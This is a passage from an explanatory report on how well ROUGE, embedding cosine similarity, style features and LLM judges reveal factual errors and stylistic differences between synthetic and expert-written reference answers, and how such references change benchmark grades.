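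Nam and colleagues suspected that the encoders were responding to style. They took two comments on mathematics with low similarity scores and rewrote them more formally without changing the content. Similarity rose by between 17% and 82%, depending on which of five encoders was used, whereas GPT-4.1's rating rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%. Two comments are too few to show how large the effect usually is, but the test does show that cosine similarity can rise substantially when the ideas stay the same.

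## Can the scores reveal factual errors?

ROUGE and cosine similarity measure how closely a synthetic reference matches the expert's answer, not whether it is correct. A score can point to a factual error only if the expert got that point right and the error makes the two texts noticeably less alike. Many errors change too little of the text to have that effect. If the expert made the same mistake, the error makes the texts more alike.

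### A wrong detail

The altered rice answer, which gives a limit of one week instead of one day, still has a ROUGE-1 of 0.92. A single wrong word lowers the score even less in a longer answer. If a 200-word answer copies the expert's except for one wrong number, 199 words match and ROUGE-1 is 199/200, or 0.995. ROUGE-2 is 197/199, or 0.99, because the number belongs to only two pairs of neighbouring words. With ten wrong numbers, the long answer would still have a ROUGE-1 of 0.95, higher than the rice answer's score with one wrong word.

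When a synthetic reference is worded differently from the expert-written one, an error is hard to tell from a harmless difference. The correct paraphrase "Leftover rice should be refrigerated and finished by the next day" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.35. Changing "day" to "week" makes it wrong, while changing "and" to "then" leaves it correct, but either edit lowers the score to 0.26 because it removes one matching word.

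A wrong number can have just as little effect on cosine similarity, although the effect is not as simple to calculate. With mean pooling, the number's own vector makes up 1/200 of the average for a 200-token answer, but changing the number also alters the vectors of the tokens around it. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 encoders represent numbers. Each question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller ones 51%.

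This test is harder than detecting that two numbers differ, because the encoder also has to place "over 15%" closer to 20% than to 5%. The result still gives little reason to expect cosine similarity to distinguish a blood pressure of 120/80 from one of 180/110, an example the researchers use to show why numbers matter.

BERTScore can rise when a number becomes wrong. In one example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. The researchers were searching for harmful edits that BERTScore failed to penalize, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

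### Omissions and additions

Omissions lower ROUGE recall in proportion to the number of missing words, regardless of their importance. Suppose a 200-word expert answer ends with a ten-word warning, and the synthetic reference copies everything else. Recall is 0.95, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.97, the same as if the ten missing words had been small talk.

The position of missing text also affects cosine similarity. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the embedding of a whole text with those of its parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the cosine was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. Lee and colleagues similarly found that edits near the start of a document lower the cosine most. Warnings and exceptions often come last, so the cosine may fall least when a model omits them.

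An unsupported addition lowers ROUGE precision and leaves recall unchanged. If the synthetic reference repeats the expert's rice answer and adds "Reheating makes older rice safe", its F1 falls to 24/29, or 0.83. That claim is dangerous because some bacteria in rice produce toxins that survive heat. Adding the harmless sentence "Cover it to prevent drying" instead gives the same score.

Embeddings also have trouble with plausible claims that go beyond the evidence. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how far answers were from the documents they were supposed to draw on. One set included false answers written by ChatGPT, most of which introduced an error through a subtle rewording or inference. A cosine threshold that caught about 95% of these false answers also flagged every faithful one. A newer OpenAI encoder did no better. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, caught 67% of the false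 answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful ones. When Sinha loosened the threshold so that the embeddings also caught 67%, they still flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. Sinha compared answers with source documents, which are usually longer than an expert's answer, so the rates could differ when the comparison is with an expert's answer.

### Errors that the expert shares

If the expert had written "one week" by mistake, a synthetic reference that repeated the whole sentence would have a ROUGE and a cosine of 1. Correcting the limit to one day would lower ROUGE-1 to 0.92 and probably lower the cosine slightly. The false version would score higher because neither calculation uses any information about rice beyond the two texts.

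The expert and the model may make the same error when they rely on the same outdated guideline, or when a mistake is so common that the model learned it from many texts. Adding a second expert won't help if that expert makes the same error. Only a source outside the comparison, such as a current guideline or a new measurement, can expose it.

Human judgments are also least reliable on difficult cases. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, TRUE, which examined 80 examples where its three best automatic checks all disagreed with the human label. The human label was wrong in 35 of them.

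### Correct answers that score low

A correct synthetic reference can also score badly because of how the expert answered. In *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025), a biodiversity expert rated 100 answers about plants. One question was about the colour of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets, and the reference was "The hairs are white". The model answered that semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs covered the underside. The expert gave this answer 5 out of 5 for accuracy and completeness, but its ROUGE-L was 0.22.

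In another case, the model was asked about the base of the leaves and correctly called it wedge-shaped. The answer got full marks for accuracy and completeness, but its ROUGE-L was 0.47 because the reference also described the tip, which was not part of the question.

Over all 100 answers, ROUGE-L correlated with the expert's accuracy ratings at 0.29 and BERTScore at 0.32. Most answers were accurate, with an average rating of 4.74, which left little variation for any score to predict. *MORQA* found similarly modest correlations on medical answers.

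The expert may also have given one of several acceptable answers. *The Illusion of Progress* describes a question that asks for one element shown on a topographic map. The reference was "Relief" and the model answered "Elevation", which the researchers consider equivalent in this context, but the ROUGE score is 0 because the two share no words. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.50 because it shares half its words with the reference "24 episodes". A correct answer can also score low because the reference is outdated. If an expert named a prime minister who has since left office, a model that correctly names the new one loses points.

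*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) measured how much harmless rewording lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. The researchers reworded correct answers in 33 ways that kept their meaning. The average ROUGE-1 with the closest correct reference fell from 1 to 0.889, and none of the 33 passed an exact-match test. The drop in ROUGE-1 is about 22 times as large as the drop caused by one wrong number in a 200-word copy of a reference.

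TruthfulQA also provides incorrect references, and its standard procedure checks whether an answer is closer to a correct reference or an incorrect one. The results of this check did not change after the rewording, even though similarity fell. A builder could use the same check where the likely mistakes are known, but it might still misclassify an altered copy of a correct reference.

### Tests that insert errors

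Researchers can measure how a score responds to errors by starting with a correct text, adding mistakes and scoring it again. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, did this with human-written summaries of film scripts. GPT-4o replaced a few words in every sentence to make it false. The researchers then compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with their own score, which splits a summary into small claims and checks each against the script. The last row shows how GPT-4o-mini's own summaries of the scripts scored in a separate part of the study:

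| Summary | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Fact-checking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 100 | 100 | 95.42 |
| Reference with an error in every sentence | 81.61 | 92.15 | 40.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini's summary | 12.68 | 60.01 | 81.05 |

The errors lowered ROUGE-L by about 18 points and BERTScore by about 8, while the fact-checking score fell by more than half. The last row matters more to a builder, because a summary with an error in every sentence scores far higher on ROUGE-L and BERTScore than GPT-4o-mini's summary, which is mostly accurate according to the fact-checking score. That score is imperfect. Its rank correlation with people's ratings of factual accuracy was 0.43 on short stories and 0.47 on books, compared with 0.31 and −0.18 for ROUGE-L.

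In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) inserted one, two or many errors into reports on chest CT scans. Inserting many errors lowered BERTScore by only 0.02. GREEN, a score from a model that counts errors in radiology reports, fell by 0.61. F1-RadGraph, which compares the findings in two reports and the relations among those findings, fell by 0.40. After a single error, even these two specialist scores fell by less than 0.1.

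The researchers also asked a language model to rephrase computer-written reports without changing their clinical meaning. The rephrasing lowered the general text scores, including ROUGE and BERTScore, by 1% to 49%. A language model made both kinds of edit, and nobody independently checked that the errors were real or that the rephrased reports kept their clinical meaning.

Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers mostly from Wikipedia, and had a language model introduce progressively worse errors into each answer in four steps. In one 76-word passage about American Independence Day, the first step moves the date from July 4 to August 5. By the last step, the passage calls the day an unofficial event, gives the year as 1781 and says the colonies were no longer under Spanish rule.

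The study tested LLM judges and programs that check each claim separately, but ROUGE-1 is easy to calculate for this example. Against the original passage, the first corrupted version scores 0.97 and the last scores 0.82. The correct rice paraphrase scored 0.35.

An older test, *GO FIGURE* (2020), had more mixed results. Gharsallah and colleagues report that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were often invalid measures of factual accuracy in this test and sometimes rose as errors increased. However, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-3 and BERTScore were among the better measures on one collection of news summaries. Errors that didn't involve names were hard to detect with the standard scores.

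### Training an encoder to focus on facts

If the problem lies in how encoders learn, different training might fix it. Adeola (2026) tried this in *Focus On Facts* with 83,263 sets of three texts. Each set contains a passage from Wikipedia, a scientific abstract, a short story or a logic exercise, along with two versions of it written by a language model. The first is longer and in a different style, but is supposed to keep every fact. The second keeps nearly all the wording but changes one fact or logical relation, for example by replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one.

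An encoder that put facts first would give the faithful rewrite a higher cosine with the original than the altered near-copy. Adeola computed the margin for each set, which is the first cosine minus the second. A positive margin means that the order is right. Adeola then trained F2LLM-v2-80M, a small general-purpose encoder, to rank the faithful rewrite first, using the contrastive method that many encoders use. These are the results on 8,327 sets that Adeola had kept out of the training:

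| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the faithful rewrite | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
| Average cosine with the altered near-copy | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
| Average margin | −0.1650 | +0.0329 |
| Sets with the faithful rewrite ranked first | 0.42% | 29.37% |

Before training, the near-copy with the false fact ranked first in 99.58% of sets. Training moved the margin in the right direction in 98.5% of sets, but often not far enough, so the faithful rewrite still ranked first in only 29.37%. The average margin could become positive because the correct margins were larger in size than the incorrect ones. For example, margins of −0.01, −0.01 and +0.12 average +0.033, although only one is correct.

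In this test, as in Frias's naive comparison, the text closer in wording is further in meaning, so the test can't show how the encoder would rank two texts with equally similar wording. Still, a builder who picks the candidate reference with the highest cosine similarity could choose a false near-copy over a faithful rewrite.

The faithful rewrites were also much longer, averaging 574 words, while the originals and the near-copies each averaged 116. This difference explains part of the encoder's poor result before training. The average margin was −0.217 in the quarter of sets with the most expansion and −0.119 in the quarter with the least, so even the least expanded rewrites scored lower than the near-copies on average.

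The trained encoder could also have looked better than it was because the faithful version was nearly always longer and more ornate. It could have learned to score that style higher without learning much about facts. Adeola checked whether longer rewrites got larger margins and found almost no correlation (−0.02). This makes it less likely that the encoder simply scored texts higher the longer they were, but it doesn't rule out that it scored expanded texts above unexpanded ones in general. Adeola acknowledges this and recommends near-copies that match the rewrites in length and style.

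About 17% of the rewrites were too long for the encoder, which cut off their endings and possibly some of the facts. Among the rewrites that fit, the success rate was slightly higher, at 30.2%. Nobody checked the generated texts for accuracy, and one printed "faithful" rewrite describes a game as popular when the original says only that one person loves it.

Training also made the encoder worse at handling partial matches. The cosine for a football summary that experts had rated fully consistent with its article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, apparently because the summary left out details. For another summary, which combined real footballers' names with false claims, the cosine rose from 0.41 to 0.89. Across 1,600 summaries, the correlation between cosine and experts' consistency ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Adeola presents the encoder as a research tool and warns against using it as a general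 measure of factual accuracy.

### When a low score counts as an error

*The Illusion of Progress* examined the effect of treating a low ROUGE score as proof that an answer is false. It studied hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to predict when a model has made something up. Testing a detector requires knowing which answers are false, and in one set of labels, answers were labelled false if their ROUGE-L score was below 0.3.

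Three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers to Google queries. The ROUGE rule caught 95.7% of the answers they considered wrong, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o-mini caught the same share, and 73.6% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so neither method's figures would apply to an ordinary sample.

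The choice of labels changed how good the detectors looked. One detector used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words in its answer. On Mistral's answers, this detector's AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the higher score the drop is 31%.

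An answer's word count alone predicted the ROUGE labels with an AUROC of 0.934 and GPT-4o-mini's labels with an AUROC of 0.634. ROUGE had labeled many long answers false only because of their length. Repeating an answer's sentences four times, which added no information, raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

BERTScore was worse than ROUGE at separating answers that GPT-4o-mini labeled correct from those it labeled incorrect. For the two models tested, BERTScore's AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.73, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE.

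The ROUGE rule caught most errors here because many of the references were only a few words long. If the right answer is a single name, a wrong name usually shares no words with it. But a paragraph that matches the expert's except for one wrong name would pass easily.

### Using low scores to find answers to inspect

Very low scores are useful for finding answers that don't address the question. In another part of Sinha's study, the false answers were correct answers to other questions on similar topics. A score that combined cosine similarity with two other measures caught about 96% of them without flagging any faithful answers. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), which tested scores for summaries, found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L also fell as off-topic content increased, with a rank correlation of −1. Some newer scores that researchers recommend as more sensitive to content were the least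 reliable at detecting it.

When a qualified person reads the lowest-scoring pairs, ROUGE precision and recall can help them decide what to look for. High recall with low precision suggests that the synthetic reference adds material, while high precision with low recall suggests that it leaves something out. If both are low, the synthetic reference may not address the question, or it may just be worded differently.

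Automatically deleting low-scoring references would remove good ones, such as the full answer about white hairs. The reader should also check the expert's answer against a current source, because the score may be low when the expert's answer is too brief, out of date or wrong.

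## Can the scores show a difference in style?

A low ROUGE score shows that two answers use different words, but a difference in style is only one of many possible reasons. A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that the answers mean the same thing, so a high cosine with a low ROUGE isn't enough to show that they differ only in style.

### Wording and style can change separately

These are the F1 scores of six answers against the expert's "Store cooked rice in the fridge and eat it within one day":

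| Answer | What changed | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep leftover rice in a refrigerator and finish it inside 24 hours" | Synonyms | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| "Eat cooked rice within one day and store it in the fridge" | Order | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| The expert's answer, plus "Cool it quickly. Cover it well. Label the box." | Length and content | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| "Rinse rice before cooking and use two cups of water per cup" | Content | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
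| "You could probably store cooked rice in the fridge and eat it within one day, I think" | Hedging | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| "STORE COOKED RICE IN THE FRIDGE AND EAT IT WITHIN ONE DAY!!!" | Tone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four answers keep the expert's clipped, instructional style, yet all lose points. The last two sound quite different from the expert and score at least 0.81. ROUGE ignores capitals and punctuation, so the shouting doesn't affect its score. Even two experts with similar styles may share few words.

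Nam and colleagues' formal rewrites showed that cosine similarity doesn't separate style from meaning either. A high cosine similarity between a synthetic and an expert reference may therefore come partly from a shared style.

Hedging is a difficult case because it belongs to both. "Probably" makes an answer sound less confident, but it also weakens the claim.

### Measuring style directly

Researchers usually describe a text's style by counting features such as sentence length, hedges, pronouns and function words ("the", "of", "but"). The expert's rice answer has one sentence of 12 words, two commands, no hedges and no "you". "Pop your leftover rice in the fridge and you've got a day!" has a contraction and addresses the reader twice.

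Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared human and model writing on 66 features compiled by the linguist Douglas Biber. They started with 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave the first chunk to six models, prompted each to continue it for 500 words in the same style, and compared the results with the human author's second chunk. They removed texts for which a model refused or wrote too little, which left 8,290.

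GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "refrigerate the rice, keeping it covered", 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often and the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts.

A classifier using only the 66 features assigned each text to one of seven sources (the human authors or one of the six models). It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its errors were between two versions of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of model texts as human. Its accuracy was typically 93% to 98% when it distinguished human texts from those of a single model.

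The two Llama models without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, were much closer to human style. Builders normally use instruction-tuned models, so their synthetic references probably have the same dense, noun-heavy style.

Those models date from 2024, but later studies have found similar differences. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple classifier using only style features was over 90% accurate for most models, though only 79.45% for GPT-OSS 120B. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 50% fewer pronouns in essays written with models than in essays people wrote without them. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the builder's case because it included expert writing. It found that model texts had longer words, more present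 participles and more nominalizations than either the experts' texts or students' reports. Changing the prompt may not remove these differences, since *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that prompting reduced some of them only marginally.

Style is harder to measure in short reference answers. A 12-word answer may have no participial clauses whether an expert or a model wrote it, so a builder should count features over the whole set of answers before comparing rates.

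### What happened when models imitated and rewrote people

*Catch Me If You Can?* shows how little the usual scores can change when style changes. The researchers collected emails, blogs, news articles and Reddit posts by 400 everyday authors. For each test text, six models received a summary and five other samples of the author's writing, then wrote their own version. Four of the models also wrote a version from the summary alone.

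The researchers trained one program to name the five likeliest authors of a text and used a commercial detector, GPTZero, to judge whether a person had written it. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Measure | Summary only | With five samples | Author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT cosine with the original | 0.75 | 0.78 | – |
| ROUGE-L with the original | 0.21 | 0.26 | – |
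| Right author in the top five, emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Right author in the top five, blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |
| Detector judged human, blogs | 0.8% | 18.7% | 99.5% |

The samples more than doubled the share of emails and blogs that the program linked to the right author, but cosine similarity rose by only 0.03 and ROUGE-L by 0.05. Across models, cosine similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.78 and ROUGE-L from 0.19 to 0.26. A builder who saw only those scores could not tell whether a model had matched an author's style well, badly or not at all.

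However, the authorship results depend partly on content. For news articles, the program put the right author in its top five 87.7% of the time even when Gemini had seen no samples, probably because each journalist covers particular topics. The detector's results also varied widely between models. It classified fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's blog posts as human-written, and the researchers suspect it is better at recognizing GPT models.

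In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro instead rewrote existing texts, 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, in response to neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text". The researchers then scored each text's complexity by averaging five features. Four describe vocabulary, such as the share of different words, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words.

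The rewritten texts were more alike in complexity than the originals. The paper reports that the variance of the score fell by 21% to 50% across datasets and models. Llama's rephrasing of the Reddit stories roughly halved it, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. The variance rose for one combination, from 0.0090 to 0.0111, when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

Rewriting also removed clues about the writers. On a separate set of texts by people with known traits, classifiers that predicted age, gender, personality and other traits lost about six percentage points of F1 on average after rewriting.

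The claim that the rewrites kept the original meaning rests mainly on cosine similarity, which was above 0.95 for 87% of the pairs. The researchers compared each text only with its own rewrite, so readers can't tell how high unrelated stories would score. The human check of 20 pairs is better evidence, but the sample is small and even the top rating allows "minor differences". In the paper's example, a man tied to a chair describes his bonds, and the more concise rewrite leaves out any mention of the leather, the wood, and his wrists and legs. Those omissions hardly matter in a story, but a similar cut could remove an exception from a medical answer.

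The rewriting model in this study is given the original text, but a model that writes a synthetic reference normally isn't given the expert's answer. Even perfect preservation of content in this study would therefore not show that synthetic and expert-written references agree.

Scores for individual pairs can't show a loss of variety, because variety is a property of the whole set. Suppose three experts write sentences of 8, 14 and 20 words, and the model always writes 14. The average is 14 words in both cases, but the model's sentences don't vary in length. A builder should compare the spread of each feature as well as its average.

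### Why feature profiles score high by default

A list of feature counts can serve as a vector, and SCALEFeedback, the collection of synthetic student assignments, used cosine similarity to compare such profiles. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Open Synthetic University Assignment Rubric and Submission Dataset*, report these averages for real and synthetic versions:

| Profile | Assignment descriptions | Student submissions |
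|---|---|---|
| 83 stylistic and psychological word features (LIWC) | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| 68 readability and syntax indices (Coh-Metrix) | 0.995 | 0.944 |

Scores this high are weaker evidence of similar style than they seem. Counts and percentages can't be negative, so the cosine between two lists of them can't fall below 0. Some features also have large values in every text, and these dominate the cosine.

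Suppose one answer has 50% function words, 20% nouns, 4% hedges and 3% contractions, and another has 45% function words, 30% nouns and no hedges or contractions. Despite these differences, the cosine similarity between the two sets of percentages is (50 × 45 + 20 × 30) ÷ 2,925, or 0.97.

Standardizing the features solves much of this problem. For each feature, the program subtracts the average for human answers and divides by the standard deviation. If the averages are 48, 24, 2 and 1.5 and the standard deviations are 4, 4, 1 and 1, the two profiles become (0.5, −1, 2, 1.5) and (−0.75, 1.5, −2, −1.5). Their cosine is now −0.99, because the answers differ from the average in opposite directions.

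Qian and colleagues do not report profile cosines for unrelated assignments, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.976 any two submissions would share. They warn readers not to confuse similar style with "cognitive or pedagogical equivalence", and their marking results support the warning. Real submissions that scored below 40 out of 100 averaged 18 marks, while their synthetic counterparts averaged 48. The average profile similarity did not reveal that the model had trouble writing work as bad as the worst students' work.

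*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers a better scale. It measures how far a model's text is from a comparable human text on established dimensions of style, then divides the average difference by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive chunks of human text. A large result means the model differs from people by more than human writing normally varies. A builder with two expert answers to each question could scale the differences the same way.

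### Encoders trained on style

An encoder can also learn to place texts by style. According to *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for such encoders, most learn by contrastive training, often with two texts by the same author matched and contrasted with texts by other authors. But authors tend to return to the same subjects, so an encoder can do well by recognizing topics. To discourage this, *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) controlled for topic when choosing the training pairs, and *StyleDistance* (2024) used synthetic examples with the same content in different styles.

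The STEL-or-Content test checks whether the training worked. It gives the encoder a sentence and two options, one in the same style on another subject and the other a paraphrase in a different style. The encoder has to pick the one in the same style. For the expert's rice answer, the right choice would be "Rinse rice before cooking and use two cups of water per cup", and the wrong one "Pop your leftover rice in the fridge and you've got a day!" *StyleDistance* found that only encoders trained to ignore content ranked style above content.

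Using both kinds of encoder can reveal differences that one alone would miss. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2025) compared the themes that human researchers and three models identified in interviews with 24 patients. A general encoder hardly distinguished the groups, with average cosines of 0.518 between human and model themes and 0.529 between different models' themes. With StyleDistance, which compares style, the human themes had a cosine of 0.949 with Gemini's, about the same as their average of 0.950 with each other, but only 0.722 with Claude's.

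The general encoder also missed large differences in content. Two of the original researchers judged that Claude had covered 58% of the human themes, Gemini 42% and GPT-4o none. The study had only 12 human themes, and the prompts asked the models to imitate one of the researchers.

Style encoders are not reliable in every setting. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested whether different measures could pick which of two texts was closer in style to a sample of an author's writing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

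| Measure | Same author or another author in another genre | Same author or another author in the same genre | Model text written with or without a style sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85.4% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |

So ROUGE does carry some information about style, at least when it is used to compare two candidates with the same sample. That doesn't help the usual argument for synthetic references, which relies on a single low score with no second candidate. The last column is the most relevant because both texts respond to the same request. StyleDistance was only slightly better than guessing, and even GPT-4.1 chose wrongly about a third of the time. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, since giving a model a style sample doesn't guarantee that its text will be closer to the author's style.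 A majority vote among BLEU, two ROUGE scores and two style encoders reached 68.2%, so a builder without access to a strong judge could combine several weak measures.

### Asking a classifier to tell the answers apart

A classifier can test for a difference in style without the builder deciding in advance which features matter. The builder labels each answer "expert" or "model", then trains the classifier on the answers to, for example, 80 questions and tests it on the answers to another 20. Both answers to a question must stay in the same group, so that the classifier can't use what it learned about that question's content. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference, while one near 100% means the two sets differ consistently.

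With only 40 test answers, 60% could easily be luck. Repeating the test with a different 20 questions held out each time, until all have been used, gives a steadier figure.

The classifier should use only style features, because one trained on the full text may rely on content. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers learned to tell which model had written a text. Their accuracy was about the same on texts that another model had paraphrased or translated into Chinese, which suggests that they had learned much besides wording. Builders should also remove formatting and compare answers of similar length, or the classifier may learn only that models write more bullet points or longer answers.

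Features that look stylistic can reflect content. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more dates in human-written scientific texts than in model paraphrases, partly because models often removed references when asked to improve a text. A classifier that used dates would be detecting missing information.

If one expert wrote all the expert references, the classifier may learn that person's habits instead of a general difference between experts and models. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, programs that judged whether two human texts had the same author were right 88% to 91% of the time, so individual habits can be easy to detect. The builder should use several experts and test the classifier on answers from an expert left out of its training data. Training another classifier to tell two experts apart would show how much accuracy can come from personal differences alone.

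The builder should also train the classifier on the kind of answers the benchmark contains. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their classifiers to research abstracts from a different collection, accuracy dropped sharply, and the classifiers trained on text from the Llama models without instruction tuning did no better than guessing.

### When style matters for a reference

Style matters little when a grader checks specific facts. "One day, tops!" is as good a reference as the expert's sentence if the marking scheme covers only the time limit.

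A difference in style matters much more when a program grades answers by similarity to the reference, because a correct but chatty answer can lose points if the reference is formal. LLM judges may also favour prose that reads like a model's. If the references double as training examples, a model may learn their style along with their facts.

Sometimes style is part of an answer's quality. A reference answer to a frightened patient's question should be kind and easy to read, and one about uncertain evidence should keep the expert's hedges. In such cases, whoever writes the marking scheme should specify which features of style count, since a general similarity score can't be used to distinguish a useful hedge from a verbal habit.

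People can notice a difference in style without valuing an answer any more or less. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants correctly identified the source of both a therapist's answer and a model's about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 16% by chance. Whether they could tell the answers apart did not significantly predict their ratings.

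## Do synthetic references change the grades that models receive?

They can, sometimes by enough to reverse a ranking, though synthetic references that people have checked may work nearly as well as expert ones.

A reference is good enough if graders who use it give answers the right grades. ROUGE and cosine similarity can't measure this, because they compare one reference with another and don't use the answers being graded.

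### Swapping the references

The direct test is to grade the same answers twice, once with the expert references and once with the synthetic ones. The questions, the grader and the grading instructions stay the same. Suppose four systems get these scores out of 100:

| System | Expert references | Synthetic references | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| B | 66 | 74 | +8 |
| C | 61 | 75 | +14 |
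| D | 55 | 63 | +8 |
| Average | 63 | 72.5 | +9.5 |

The average rises by 9.5 points, which matters if a score has a fixed meaning. If the pass mark were 70, only A would pass with the expert references, but A, B and C would pass with the synthetic ones.

A rise of 8 points for every system would leave the ranking unchanged, but C gains 14 and overtakes B. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, and it ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four systems make six pairs and only one changes order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With so few systems, 0.67 is weak evidence of agreement, because a random ordering would score at least that high one time in six.

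Averages and rankings can also hide changes in individual verdicts. On 100 questions, A's gain of 8 points could mean that eight answers went from fail to pass and no other verdicts changed. It could also mean that 20 answers went from fail to pass and 12 went from pass to fail. In the second case, anyone using the verdicts to find A's mistakes would get a very different list.

Some verdicts change even when the references stay the same. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models grade the same exam answers three times, and 73% of the repeated gradings were identical. The builder should therefore first grade twice with the expert references to see how many verdicts change by chance.

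A changed verdict shows that the two references disagree, but not which one is right. Qualified people have to mark the answers themselves to find that out.

### Comparing the grades with experts' marks

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected such marks for 1,200 answers, from six models that each answered the same 200 questions. Of these, 160 were new questions on business and finance, with references written by experts in those fields. The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. GPT-4 had written the references for those 40, and the researchers found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent and corrected them by hand.

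Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as correct, incorrect, or not sure. The researchers dropped answers without a clear majority verdict, which left 1,036. Five of the models then graded these answers with no reference, with a reference they wrote themselves, or with the human-written one.

The study measures agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

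kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and the analysts agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. These were the results:

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
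| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Every judge did best with the human references. Qwen, a small model, agreed with the analysts more when it had human references (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own (0.52). The order reversed on a second task, picking the correct answer from a pair, where GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.64 and Qwen with human ones reached 0.56. In the abstract of a revised version, Krumdick and colleagues leave out the comparison between weak and strong judges and instead emphasize that judges without a correct reference agree well with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves.

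The evidence for that second claim is stronger. In the paired task, GPT-4o with its own references had a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on those it had got wrong. With human references, the figures were 0.86 and 0.80. A builder who tested synthetic references mainly on easy questions could therefore miss most of the drop in agreement.

The analysts could also see the human references when they marked the answers, which may have raised their agreement with judges given the same references. If a reference left out an acceptable alternative, the analysts and the judge could both have rejected it, and this would have counted as agreement.

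### Correctness matters more than authorship

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether human references worked better because people wrote them or because they were right. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, they compared five conditions:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's, which people had judged correct | 0.61 |
| Reference for a random other question | 0.50 |
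| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that checking a model's references can be enough, though a real gap of 0.08 is still possible. Both kinds of correct reference did far better than the wrong ones.

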